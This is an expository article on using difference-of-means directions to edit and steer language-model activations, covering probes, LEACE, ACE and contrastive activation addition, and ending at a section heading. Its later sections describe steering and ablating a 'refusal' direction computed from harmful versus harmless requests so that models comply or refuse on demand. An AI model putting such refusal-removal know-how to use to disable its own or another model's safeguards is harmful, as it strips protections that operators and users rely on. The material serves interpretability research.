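# Difference-of-means directions as defaults for concept editing and steering

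## Finding a concept in a model's activations

Concept editing means changing a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) to give a concept such as truth, gender or the refusal of a request more or less influence on its output. Most of this work concerns large language models. Researchers usually pick a direction in activation space, then either move the activations along it or remove their component along it. The simplest choice is the difference of means, which is the model's average activation on examples with the concept minus its average on examples without it. In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Nora Belrose argued that this direction is also the best choice in the worst case, when nobody knows exactly which concept the model relies on.

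### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), for example, uses representations of between 768 and 5,376 numbers. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

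Treating a concept as a direction assumes that activations further along that direction represent more of the concept. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If this assumption holds, a linear readout (a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant) can predict the concept. A probe is a linear readout trained on labelled activations.

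Models don't represent every concept as a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. Rewording the feature can be enough to change the result. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

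A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. One reason to edit activations is to test whether it does, by removing the concept and seeing what changes as the model continues running. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, did this with parts of speech. It also removed gender from the representations of short biographies so that a classifier of professions would rely less on gender.

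The other reason to find a concept's direction is to change the model's behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) added a "sycophancy" direction to a chat model's activations and asked it about a proposal to eat only dessert. The model called it a great idea. When they subtracted the direction instead, the model declined to recommend the diet.

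### Computing the difference of means

The recipe is short. Collect examples with the concept and examples without it. Fix a layer and a token position, run the model on every example, and record the activation there. Average each group and subtract. If x is the activation and Z is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest, then

δ = E[x | Z = 1] − E[x | Z = 0],

where E[x | Z = 1] is the mean activation of the examples with the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, computed a δ for truth from statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", half of the work being to decide where in the model to look. They settled, for the model LLaMA-2-13B, on layer 15 and the punctuation mark that ends the statement.

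They found where to read the activations by patching. They ran the model on a prompt that ended in a false statement (Chicago is in Canada) and on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Then they copied single activations from the true run into the false one and measured how far each copy pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". Three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement, and those just before the answer. The middle group looked like the place where the model represented the whole statement but had not yet computed its answer. Activations one token earlier, over the statement's last word, would have been a worse choice because they sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

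Panickssery and colleagues computed a δ at every layer, edited with each, and kept the layer with the largest effect on held-out questions. This was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. Middle layers tend to work best. Lee and colleagues note that this is hard to explain with existing theory, because the formal results on why linear directions should arise cover only the last layer.

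There is less agreement about token position. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* takes the last token of the instruction and nothing else, whereas *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens was consistently better than using the last one. My guess would be out of place here, but the concepts do differ: 

a text's language shows in every token, while the truth of a statement is open until its end.

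Researchers can leave δ at its original length or rescale it. Adding the unscaled δ once to each example without the concept moves their mean exactly onto the mean of the examples with it. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) instead scales every δ to length one, so that only a separate multiplier sets the strength of the edit. Each layer and token position yields its own δ, so researchers also have to choose among them. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes both choosing by hand, according to which edit has the clearest effect, and choosing by a statistic such as the similarity between candidates.

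To find each concept's direction, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of editing methods, used 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when the concept examples are fixed and N comparison examples are drawn at random, the variance of δ, summed over its coordinates, equals the summed variance of the comparison activations divided by N. Using four times as many comparison examples therefore halves the typical error.

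The error also makes δ too long, because the error's variance adds to δ's expected squared length. That probably explains why, in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the raw difference between the groups shrank as the number of examples grew, even though steering improved.

If the two groups differ systematically in something besides the concept, adding more examples won't fix it, because averaging only cancels random differences. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a δ computed from those statements alone could be a direction for "likely text". For the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation was −0.63, so pooling the two sets cancels much of the difference in text probability.

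Panickssery and colleagues balanced their data by using pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The question therefore cancels when the means are subtracted. The letter cancels too, as long as "A" is the answer that matches the concept as often as "B" is. The *AXBENCH* data are less controlled. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and the model under study wrote the ones without it, so the two sets differ in author as well as in concept.

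Even carefully built datasets for the same concept can give different directions. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven prompt formats and got distinct directions for the same behaviour, although they performed about equally well. So it is safer to describe δ as a property of the dataset than of the concept.

### Rival directions

The obvious alternative is to train a probe and use its weights, but these can point in a different direction from the difference of means, for a reason Marks and Tegmark illustrate. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another, not at right angles to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then changes the readout along the truth direction. Tilting the probe's weights to avoid this interference improves classification, but the weights no longer point from the false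 statements to the true ones. In the textbook case, where both classes have the same covariance Σ (the table of how the coordinates vary together), the best weights for classification are Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference of means.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Some researchers apply it to the activations and others to the differences between paired activations, but neither version is guaranteed to find the concept. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) constructed a case in which each positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector. The difference of means recovers that vector exactly. The paired differences are all identical, so they have no direction of greatest variance, and the first principal component of the activations was nearly perpendicular to the constant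 vector.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each one. It is trained without labels, so a person or another model has to work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

Finally, a researcher can train the vector by gradient descent. They add it to the activations, measure the probability the model assigns to the desired responses, and adjust the vector to raise that probability. This optimises the output directly but requires backward passes through the model, whereas computing δ requires only forward passes.

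### What equal means guarantee

Belrose's argument and much of the theory of concept erasure build on a proof in *LEACE* that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same mean activation. With two classes, this means δ = 0. A concept is linearly guarded when no linear readout of the activation predicts it with lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

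One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that for a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss of the average prediction. For example, with squared error and a target of 1, predictions of 0 and 2 each have a loss of 1, while their average, 1, has a loss of 0.

Now take any linear readout w·x + b and suppose that both classes have the mean m.

1. Split the expected loss into the part from each class.
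2. Within a class, replace every prediction by the class's average prediction. By Jensen's inequality the loss cannot rise.
3. Because the readout is linear, the average prediction is the prediction at the class mean, w·m + b.
4. Both classes share that mean, so both now receive the same prediction. This is a constant guess, and it cannot beat the best constant guess.

The original readout did no better than the constant guess in step 4, so it cannot beat the best one either.

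Conversely, if no linear readout beats the best constant guess under any convex loss, the means are equal. Cross-entropy alone is enough to show this. If a two-class probe starts with all its weights at zero and its constant set to the concept's base rate, p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ. Unless δ is zero, a small step along δ lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess. The difference of means is thus the first direction in which gradient descent moves such a probe.

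To remove the concept from every linear readout, an edit therefore only has to make the means equal. The LEACE method does this with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

A nonlinear classifier can still recover a linearly guarded concept. For example, activations might have a single coordinate, with values of −1 and +1 for examples without the concept and −3 and +3 for examples with it, all equally common. Both means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, and a probe trained with cross-entropy ends up with a weight of zero. But squaring the coordinate gives 1 for examples without the concept and 9 for examples with it, so any threshold in between separates them perfectly. Even the linear rule "above 2 means the concept is present" classifies three of the four points correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because counting correct answers is not a convex loss.

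Real activations have the same gap. Avitan and colleagues follow LEACE with a separate step to address differences in covariance between the classes, because matching the means leaves those in place. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could in principle use them. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), which introduced the notion of guardedness, also shows that several linear separators together may still pick out a two-class concept that is guarded against each one.

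He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the edit, and may not hold on new data. It does not carry over to subgroups either. They applied LEACE to representations of chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which is much more common among patients with a collapsed lung. After the edit, patients with and without a tube had the same mean representation overall, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

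## Choosing a direction when the model's own concept is unknown

Erasing a concept means hiding it from every linear readout, whereas steering only requires shifting the readout the model uses. Researchers rarely know which readout that is, because they only have labelled examples and the model may rely on something that merely correlates with the labels. In the 2023 post for EleutherAI, Belrose argued that the difference of means, δ, is the safest direction to add in this situation. Belrose was trying to explain why δ had worked so well in an experiment by Marks and Tegmark.

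### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark tested whether directions for truth change a model's answers. Each prompt contained two statements about the meanings of Spanish words, labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third for the model to label. They added a truth direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted the direction if it was true. They then scored how far the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones TRUE, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones FALSE.

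The directions came from other data, such as statements about cities. For each dataset, Marks and Tegmark compared δ with the weights of a probe trained by logistic regression. These are some of the scores from the paper's 2024 revision:

| Data for the direction | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
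| | δ | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | δ | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Probe | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | δ | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | δ | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, δ had by far the larger effect. The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the logistic probe was often better at making true statements look false.

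The edits also differed in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe output as the average true statement. For δ, this scaling gives δ itself. For any other probe, it gives the projection of δ onto the probe's direction, which is shorter. Some of δ's advantage may therefore come from the size of the edit.

The likely-text results come closest to the problem Belrose addressed, because the labels there are unrelated to truth. They record whether nonfactual text ends in the most likely token or the 100th most likely. The resulting δ still had a large effect on the smaller model's answers about truth, while the logistic probe had almost none. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this, but suggest it may be because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

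### Three theorems about better-than-chance readouts

Suppose the model computes its own concept from an activation x with a linear readout, β·x + α. Adding a vector u to x changes the readout by β·u. If researchers knew β, they would add β, because no other vector of the same length changes the readout more. Belrose asks what they should add when they don't know β and have only a set of labels, Z.

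Random labelling errors do little harm. If the mislabelled examples are typical of their true class, the two group means move towards each other, so δ gets shorter but keeps its direction. With 10% errors in each group, δ keeps 80% of its length. Systematic errors are worse. If the labels reflect popular misconceptions, or if the model tracks what people commonly believe instead of what is true, δ can point away from the model's concept no matter how many examples there are.

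Belrose's one assumption about the model's readout is that it predicts Z with a lower expected loss than any constant guess. Belrose calls such a readout admissible. The loss must be convex and monotonic, meaning that a higher readout never increases the loss on examples with the concept and never decreases it on examples without. Cross-entropy meets both conditions.

The first theorem is that β·δ > 0 for every admissible readout. To see why, suppose that β·δ ≤ 0, so that the average readout is no higher for examples with the concept than for examples without it.

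1. Replace each readout by the average for its class. By Jensen's inequality, as in the proof about equal means, the expected loss cannot rise.
2. Replace both class averages by the overall average. The readout can only go up for examples with the concept and down for the others, so again the loss cannot rise.
3. What remains is a constant guess. The original readout did no better than this guess, so it was not admissible.

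The converse holds up to a change of scale. If β·δ > 0, then cβ·x + α is admissible for some constants c > 0 and α. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss at the best constant guess is −p(1 − p)δ, so a small step along β lowers the loss whenever β·δ > 0. The rescaling is necessary because overly large weights produce confident mistakes, which can make a readout worse than a constant guess.

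Belrose states this converse for every convex monotonic loss, but it fails for the hinge loss used in support vector machines. If a concept is rare and its examples overlap heavily with the other examples, the best readout under hinge loss can be a constant guess even when δ is not zero.

The third theorem concerns the worst case. For each unit vector u, take the lowest value that β·u can approach across all admissible readouts, and choose the u for which this value is highest:

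u* = argmax over |u| = 1 of inf over admissible β of β·u.

The solution is u* = δ/|δ|. Adding δ raises every admissible readout. For any other direction u, some β has β·δ > 0 but β·u < 0. Rescaling makes this β admissible without changing either sign, so adding u would lower at least one admissible readout.

Belrose's proof lets the part of β perpendicular to δ grow without limit. Weights that large would usually be inadmissible, but the conclusion holds without that step.

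### How a probe's direction can backfire

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the class means differ by δ = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The best weights for classification, Σ⁻¹δ, then point along (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but subtracting some of it from the first cancels noise the two share.

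Now suppose the model's readout is β = (1, 2). Adding δ raises it by 2. Adding (1, −0.8) changes it by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so an edit intended to strengthen the concept weakens it. (With equally common, normally distributed classes, β would have to shrink to about half its length to be admissible under cross-entropy. The signs stay the same.)

If the model's readout is instead β = (1, −0.8), the probe's direction is the better choice because it changes the readout by 1.28 per unit of length, compared with 1 for δ. The choice matters less when activations within a class vary about equally in every direction. The two directions coincide when the variation is exactly equal (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*).

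The safer direction depends on how well the model's readout tracks the labels, and beating a constant guess is a very weak requirement. Suppose instead that the readout separates the class means by at least k of its within-class standard deviations. The probe reaches the highest possible separation in this example, 3.33. For k up to 2, δ still has the best worst case. Above 2, the direction with the best worst case turns gradually towards the probe's. At k = 3, a unit-length edit along the probe's direction moves every such readout by at least 1.65 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for δ.

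### What the guarantee leaves out

Belrose's theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. If β = (0.01, 5), adding δ raises the readout by only 0.02, while the readout's standard deviation within each class is about 5. For other admissible readouts, the increase can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Not knowing the model's own concept does limited harm when using the difference of means δ, because adding δ once shifts any linear readout by exactly the gap between that readout's averages on the two groups. If δ hardly moves a readout, that readout does little to distinguish the labelled examples, and the model is unlikely to depend on it if the labels are reasonably good.

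The same identity shows why the assumption matters. Adding δ raises the model's readout if the readout is higher on average for examples labelled as having the concept, and reduces it if the readout is lower on average for those examples. The second case can arise with real data. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y", so a δ computed from one set would point roughly from true to false in the other.

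The guarantee also holds strictly only for the exact δ, and researchers always work with an estimate that is slightly off. But a small error can reverse the effect only on readouts nearly perpendicular to δ, and the model's readout isn't nearly perpendicular if it separates the classes by a reasonable margin.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only a linear readout at the edited layer. Later layers could also respond to differences in variance, which δ misses. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* therefore passes activations through a random nonlinear map into a larger space and computes δ there, because the map can turn a difference in variance into a difference in means.

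Side effects are also outside the theorem. Adding δ moves every readout that isn't perpendicular to it, including readouts for unrelated concepts.

### The smallest change that matches the means

A separate argument for δ requires no assumption about which direction the model uses. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) considered affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that give one class the mean of the other and leave the other class unchanged. They proved that adding δ, the difference between the two means, does this with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

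This is because any edit must change the activations by this difference on average, and for a given average, the mean squared change is smallest when every activation changes by the same amount. The same reasoning applies even if the edit doesn't have to be affine.

Im and Li prove a similar result for paired examples. They show that adding the mean difference to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other constant vector. Both theorems consider only distances between activations and not the model's output, so the smallest edit isn't necessarily the most effective.

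In most of the tests by Singh and colleagues, matching only the other class's mean was less effective than matching its covariance too. They derived the smallest affine edit that matches both, and compared it with the mean-only edit on short biographies. After moving the representations of men's biographies towards those of women's, they trained a classifier to predict each person's profession and measured how much its rate of correct predictions differed by gender. With representations from the language model BERT, the gap was 0.155 before editing, 0.141 after matching the means and 0.093 after matching the covariance too. Accuracy was 79.9%, 79.7% and 78.5% respectively.

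Matching both means and covariance also reduced toxic text more than matching means alone. The share of toxic completions from the large version of GPT-2 fell from 25% to 16% with matched means and to 9% with both matched, with some loss of fluency. The two edits did about equally well only in a test of dialect bias.

Editing one class also requires knowing which class an activation belongs to. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy. For toxicity, they edited an activation whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Contrastive activation addition adds δ to every activation, including those that already express the concept, so the least-squares result doesn't directly justify it.

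Belrose independently reached a result similar to Singh and colleagues' in a follow-up post for EleutherAI. When there are two classes and the label of every example is known, the smallest edit that erases the concept also moves activations only along δ.

### Reading concepts in unfamiliar data

Belrose's 2023 post ends by leaving open why δ also seemed to work well for reading concepts from activations when the test data differed from the training data. A theorem about additive edits doesn't explain this.

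The evidence for this was mixed. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probes based on δ transferred to new datasets about as well as other probes in the larger models, but worse in the 7-billion-parameter model. Belrose's other example was a study of models that answer untruthfully in some contexts. In the study's published version, the best method was logistic regression on contrasting pairs.

In a later test, δ had an advantage under one kind of shift. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on medical yes-or-no questions written in several styles, using the layer that had worked best for textbook-style questions. It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The differences were small except on questions written like clinical notes,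 where δ was better in all four models, by 0.07 on average. When the probes used the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question, the advantage on clinical notes grew to 0.118, although both probes were less accurate there.

The two-coordinate example suggests one explanation. The probe along (1, −0.8) relies on the correlation of 0.8 to cancel noise. If the correlation in new data is −0.8 and the means stay the same, the probe's weights add noise instead, and with normally distributed classes its AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.80. A readout along δ does not depend on the correlation, so its AUROC stays at 0.92. Marks and Tegmark followed the same logic when they multiplied δ by Σ⁻¹ for test data from the training distribution but used plain δ for everything else.

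This explanation covers only shifts that leave the means in place, so δ is not protected if the difference of means changes direction. Whether it does presumably depends on how the model came to represent the concept. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one account for truth in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed.

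## Choosing the edit: adding, erasing or setting a level

Once researchers have δ, they must decide how far to move each activation along it. They can move every activation by the same amount, which strengthens or weakens the concept. Or they can move each one by an amount that depends on where it starts, which can erase the concept or set it to a chosen level. The common edits all move activations only along δ, so a small example is enough to compare them.

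### One activation, five edits

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Examples without the concept have mean m₀ = (5, 1) and examples with it have mean m₁ = (7, 1), so δ = (2, 0). The two groups are equally common, so the overall mean μ is (6, 1). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The activation to edit is x = (6.5, 2).

| Edit | Formula | Result for x | Mean squared change |
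|---|---|---|---|
| Additive edit (CAA), a = 1 | x + aδ | (8.5, 2) | 4 |
| Directional ablation | x − proj(x) | (0, 2) | 38 |
| ACE, level a = 0 | x − proj(x) + proj(m₀) + aδ | (5, 2) | 3 |
| ACE, level a = 1 | the same | (7, 2) | 3 |
| LEACE | x − [w·(x − μ) / w·δ] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ | (6.8, 2) | 1.36 |
| Oracle LEACE | x + (p − Z)δ | (7.5, 2) if Z = 0, (5.5, 2) if Z = 1 | 1 |

Here proj(x) = (δ·x / δ·δ)δ is the component of x along δ, Σ the covariance of the activations, Z the input's label, and p the share of examples with the concept. The last column is the squared distance that the edit moves an activation, averaged over all activations in the example.

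The additive edit is for steering. It shifts both group means by 2 in the first coordinate, from 5 and 7 to 7 and 9, so the gap between them stays the same and a probe can still detect the concept. Directional ablation, ACE and both versions of LEACE give the two groups the same mean, which is the condition for linear guardedness, but they move the activations to different places.

Directional ablation moves activations far outside their normal range. In this example, it sets the first coordinate to 0 for every input, although the groups average 5 and 7 with a standard deviation of 1. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) attributes the problem to an assumption that zero represents the absence of a concept. Zero is only the origin of the coordinate system, and typical activations are often far from it. Other researchers had added δ back after ablation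 to restore a behaviour, but this doesn't fix the problem. Here it gives (2, 2), whose first coordinate is still three standard deviations below the mean of the examples without the concept.

Ablation does little damage when the group means happen to have a small component along δ, so how well it works can vary between models for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Setting a level

ACE replaces zero with a measured reference point. Marshall and colleagues derive it from two conditions. At level 0 the edited activations should have the mean of the examples without the concept, and at level 1 they should have the mean of the examples with it. Start from an edit that removes the component along δ and puts back a fixed amount,

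x′ = x − proj(x) + c + ar,

where c and r are unknown vectors parallel to δ.

1. The difference x − proj(x) has no component along δ, so the component of x′ along δ is c + ar for every input.
2. At a = 0 this has to match the component of m₀, so c = proj(m₀).
3. At a = 1 it has to match the component of m₁, so c + r = proj(m₁).
4. Subtracting gives r = proj(m₁ − m₀) = δ.

The conditions therefore fix the reference point and also require r to be δ at its original length. No other direction needs a correction, because m₀ and m₁ differ only along δ.

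The additive edit uses only some of these terms, and leaving out the others affects how consistently it controls behaviour across prompts. Suppose two prompts have activations with first coordinates of 5 and 7. Adding δ gives 7 and 9, so they still differ by 2, while ACE at level 1 gives 7 for both. Marshall and colleagues call control "standardized" when the same setting produces the same degree of a behaviour for every prompt, with the behaviour absent at 0 and present at 1.

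Their test behaviour was refusal. When asked for things to keep in mind when considering a career change, Llama 3 8B wrote a list at level 0 and refused at level 1, on the grounds that it couldn't give personal advice. Under CAA, a multiplier of 0 means no edit, so whether the model refuses still depends on the prompt. But someone who only wants to make a model somewhat more cautious would want it to still treat different prompts differently, and Marshall and colleagues say that a non-standardized method may be preferable in that case.

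### How well ACE controlled refusal

Marshall and colleagues ran ACE on ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B. They computed δ at the last token of the prompt, using one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. They then edited every token's activation at the output of a single layer near the middle of the model, so later layers receive only edited activations. To judge whether each reply was a refusal, they used Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted with five worked examples.

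If control were perfectly standardized, the refusal rate would depend only on the level, and the curves for harmful and harmless prompts would coincide. On Llama 3 8B, the curves were much closer together under ACE than under CAA. ACE also gave tighter control on the other models, including some where no edit fully controlled refusal. The judge only had to recognise refusals, so the curves don't show how useful the other replies were.

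Arditi and colleagues had shown that directional ablation could control refusal in a number of models. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, directional ablation produced strings of digits and word fragments, whereas ACE produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2, as the jump from (6.5, 2) to (0, 2) would suggest. This result comes from only one model, but it shows that the reference point can matter in practice.

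Control was imperfect even where ACE worked best. On Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt became close only at levels slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or that removing it may not erase all of the model's information about the concept. The procedure also computes the means from the last token of the prompt but edits every token, and the two conditions on the means need not hold at other positions.

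Marshall and colleagues chose the layer by looking at the results of steering. A poor choice either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) criticise this method as laborious and hard to reproduce. They propose choosing the layer and token position automatically from the similarity between edited and unedited activations.

Refusal was also the only behaviour tested in the paper. A later benchmark, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), applied ACE to bias and hallucination as well, in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. ACE and directional ablation had the strongest effects on refusal and bias, but the results for hallucination were much less conclusive.

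Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have since set levels for other traits in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, using nearly the same formula as ACE. On their scale, −1 is the mean without the trait and +1 is the mean with it. Setting the level steered Llama 2 7B about as well as adding a vector did on several datasets of multiple-choice questions. The advantages they claim for setting the level are that it is easier to interpret and that applying the edit twice has the same effect as applying it once. They measured the average shift towards an answer, so their comparison doesn't test whether different prompts end up with the same behaviour.

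There is some evidence that setting a level does less damage to a model's other abilities. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that made them dishonest or dismissive, and then tried to restore honesty and compassion by editing activations. Adding a fixed vector and moving activations to a target level both worked. The fixed vector lowered scores on general benchmarks the most and led to more repetition in long conversations. The target-level edit cost general ability only when steering Llama towards honesty. But it also skipped every token that was already on the right side of a threshold, so the benefit may come from editing fewer tokens instead of from setting a level. (The direction came from logistic regression, though it was close to δ.)

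### Erasing with the smallest change

LEACE is meant for erasing a concept, not for setting its level. Its general formula, which also covers concepts with more than two classes, is

x′ = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ).

Here W = Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the labels, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling.

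With two classes, the covariance between activations and labels is p(1 − p)δ, as Belrose shows in the follow-up post for EleutherAI. P then projects onto the single direction Wδ, and the part that LEACE subtracts becomes

W⁻¹ · Wδ · (Wδ)ᵀW(x − μ) / (Wδ)ᵀ(Wδ) = δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE moves activations only along δ, and w = Σ⁻¹δ determines how far. The vector w has the direction of the best probe from the earlier sections, and it points the same way whether Σ is the covariance within classes or over all the data. Ablation and ACE also move activations along δ, but they use δ itself to determine how far.

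In the example, w points along (1, −0.8). The activation differs from the overall mean by (0.5, 1), so its readout is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The readout of δ is 2. LEACE therefore adds 0.15δ, which gives (6.8, 2).

LEACE raises the first coordinate, although it is already above the average of 6, because the two coordinates are correlated and a second coordinate of 2 predicts a first coordinate of 6 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 6.8. For every input, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so the prediction does too, and this erases the concept. Setting the first coordinate to 6 for every input would also erase it, but with a mean squared change of 2 instead of 1.36. *LEACE* proves that no affine edit that erases the concept has a smaller mean squared change, even if the measure of distance gives some coordinates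 more weight than others.

### Does adjusting for covariance help?

The largest early test of LEACE, from 2023, erased parts of speech from language models. The procedure started at the first layer, fitted LEACE there, passed the erased activations on and fitted LEACE again at the next layer. Fitting every layer on the unedited model could have failed, because each edit changes what later layers receive. These are the results for LLaMA 7B, in bits needed to encode each byte of text (lower is better):

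| Condition | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| SAL | 3.24 |
| Predictions from token frequencies alone | 2.90 |

SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an earlier method that also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores covariance. It left the model performing worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. *LEACE* takes the difference to mean that SAL damages other useful features, so a researcher using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

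That seems right, but the comparison doesn't isolate covariance. SAL also lacks a constant term, so it sets components to zero instead of to their mean. With two classes, it is the same edit as directional ablation along δ. Some of the gap between 1.73 and 3.24 may therefore come from setting components to zero, which ACE fixes without using covariance.

Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE, which adjusts for covariance, in preliminary experiments on refusal. They found that it did not make control more standardized and in many cases made things worse. They give no figures and don't explain the result.

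The example suggests one reason. After LEACE, the first coordinate still varies with the second, with a standard deviation of 0.8. This variation doesn't matter for erasure because it is unrelated to the labels. But if later layers read the concept along δ, their readout will still vary between prompts, whereas ACE makes it constant. If they read along w, LEACE makes the readout constant and ACE leaves it with a standard deviation of 0.8. The preliminary finding would make sense if refusal depended on a readout closer to δ.

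Estimation error is another possible reason. LEACE must estimate a covariance matrix for thousands of coordinates, and He and colleagues show that the squared difference in means that remains on new data after erasure grows roughly with the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples.

With enough data, LEACE leaves linear probes unable to predict the erased concept, as guaranteed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used it to erase a continuous measure of spatial extent, for which LEACE's guarantee covers only squared error. On held-out data, a linear probe explained 90% of the variance before the edit, and a probe refitted after the edit explained none. The study notes that this doesn't show whether the model later recomputes what LEACE removed.

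### When the label is known

If researchers know the label of every input, they can erase the concept with an even smaller change. Oracle LEACE regresses each coordinate on the label, keeps what the label doesn't predict and restores the overall mean. With two equally common classes, this adds δ/2 to examples without the concept and subtracts δ/2 from examples with it.

Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the label, so it can leave traces of the label in the activation. Suppose an activation has one coordinate, which is 1 for a quarter of the examples without the concept and three quarters of those with it, and 0 otherwise. The best guess of the label from this coordinate is right 75% of the time. Here δ = 0.5, so oracle LEACE adds 0.25 to the first group and subtracts 0.25 from the second. Both groups now have a mean of 0.5. But the examples without the concept have values of 0.25 and 1.25, and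 those with it have values of −0.25 and 0.75, so a nonlinear classifier can tell them apart every time.

Belrose's EleutherAI post describes the same effect in preliminary experiments, where networks trained from scratch on data edited with oracle LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Belrose therefore recommends oracle LEACE only for models that are already trained and can't adapt to the traces. Ordinary LEACE never uses the label of the input it edits, so it can't add information about that label.

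### What LEACE leaves within subgroups

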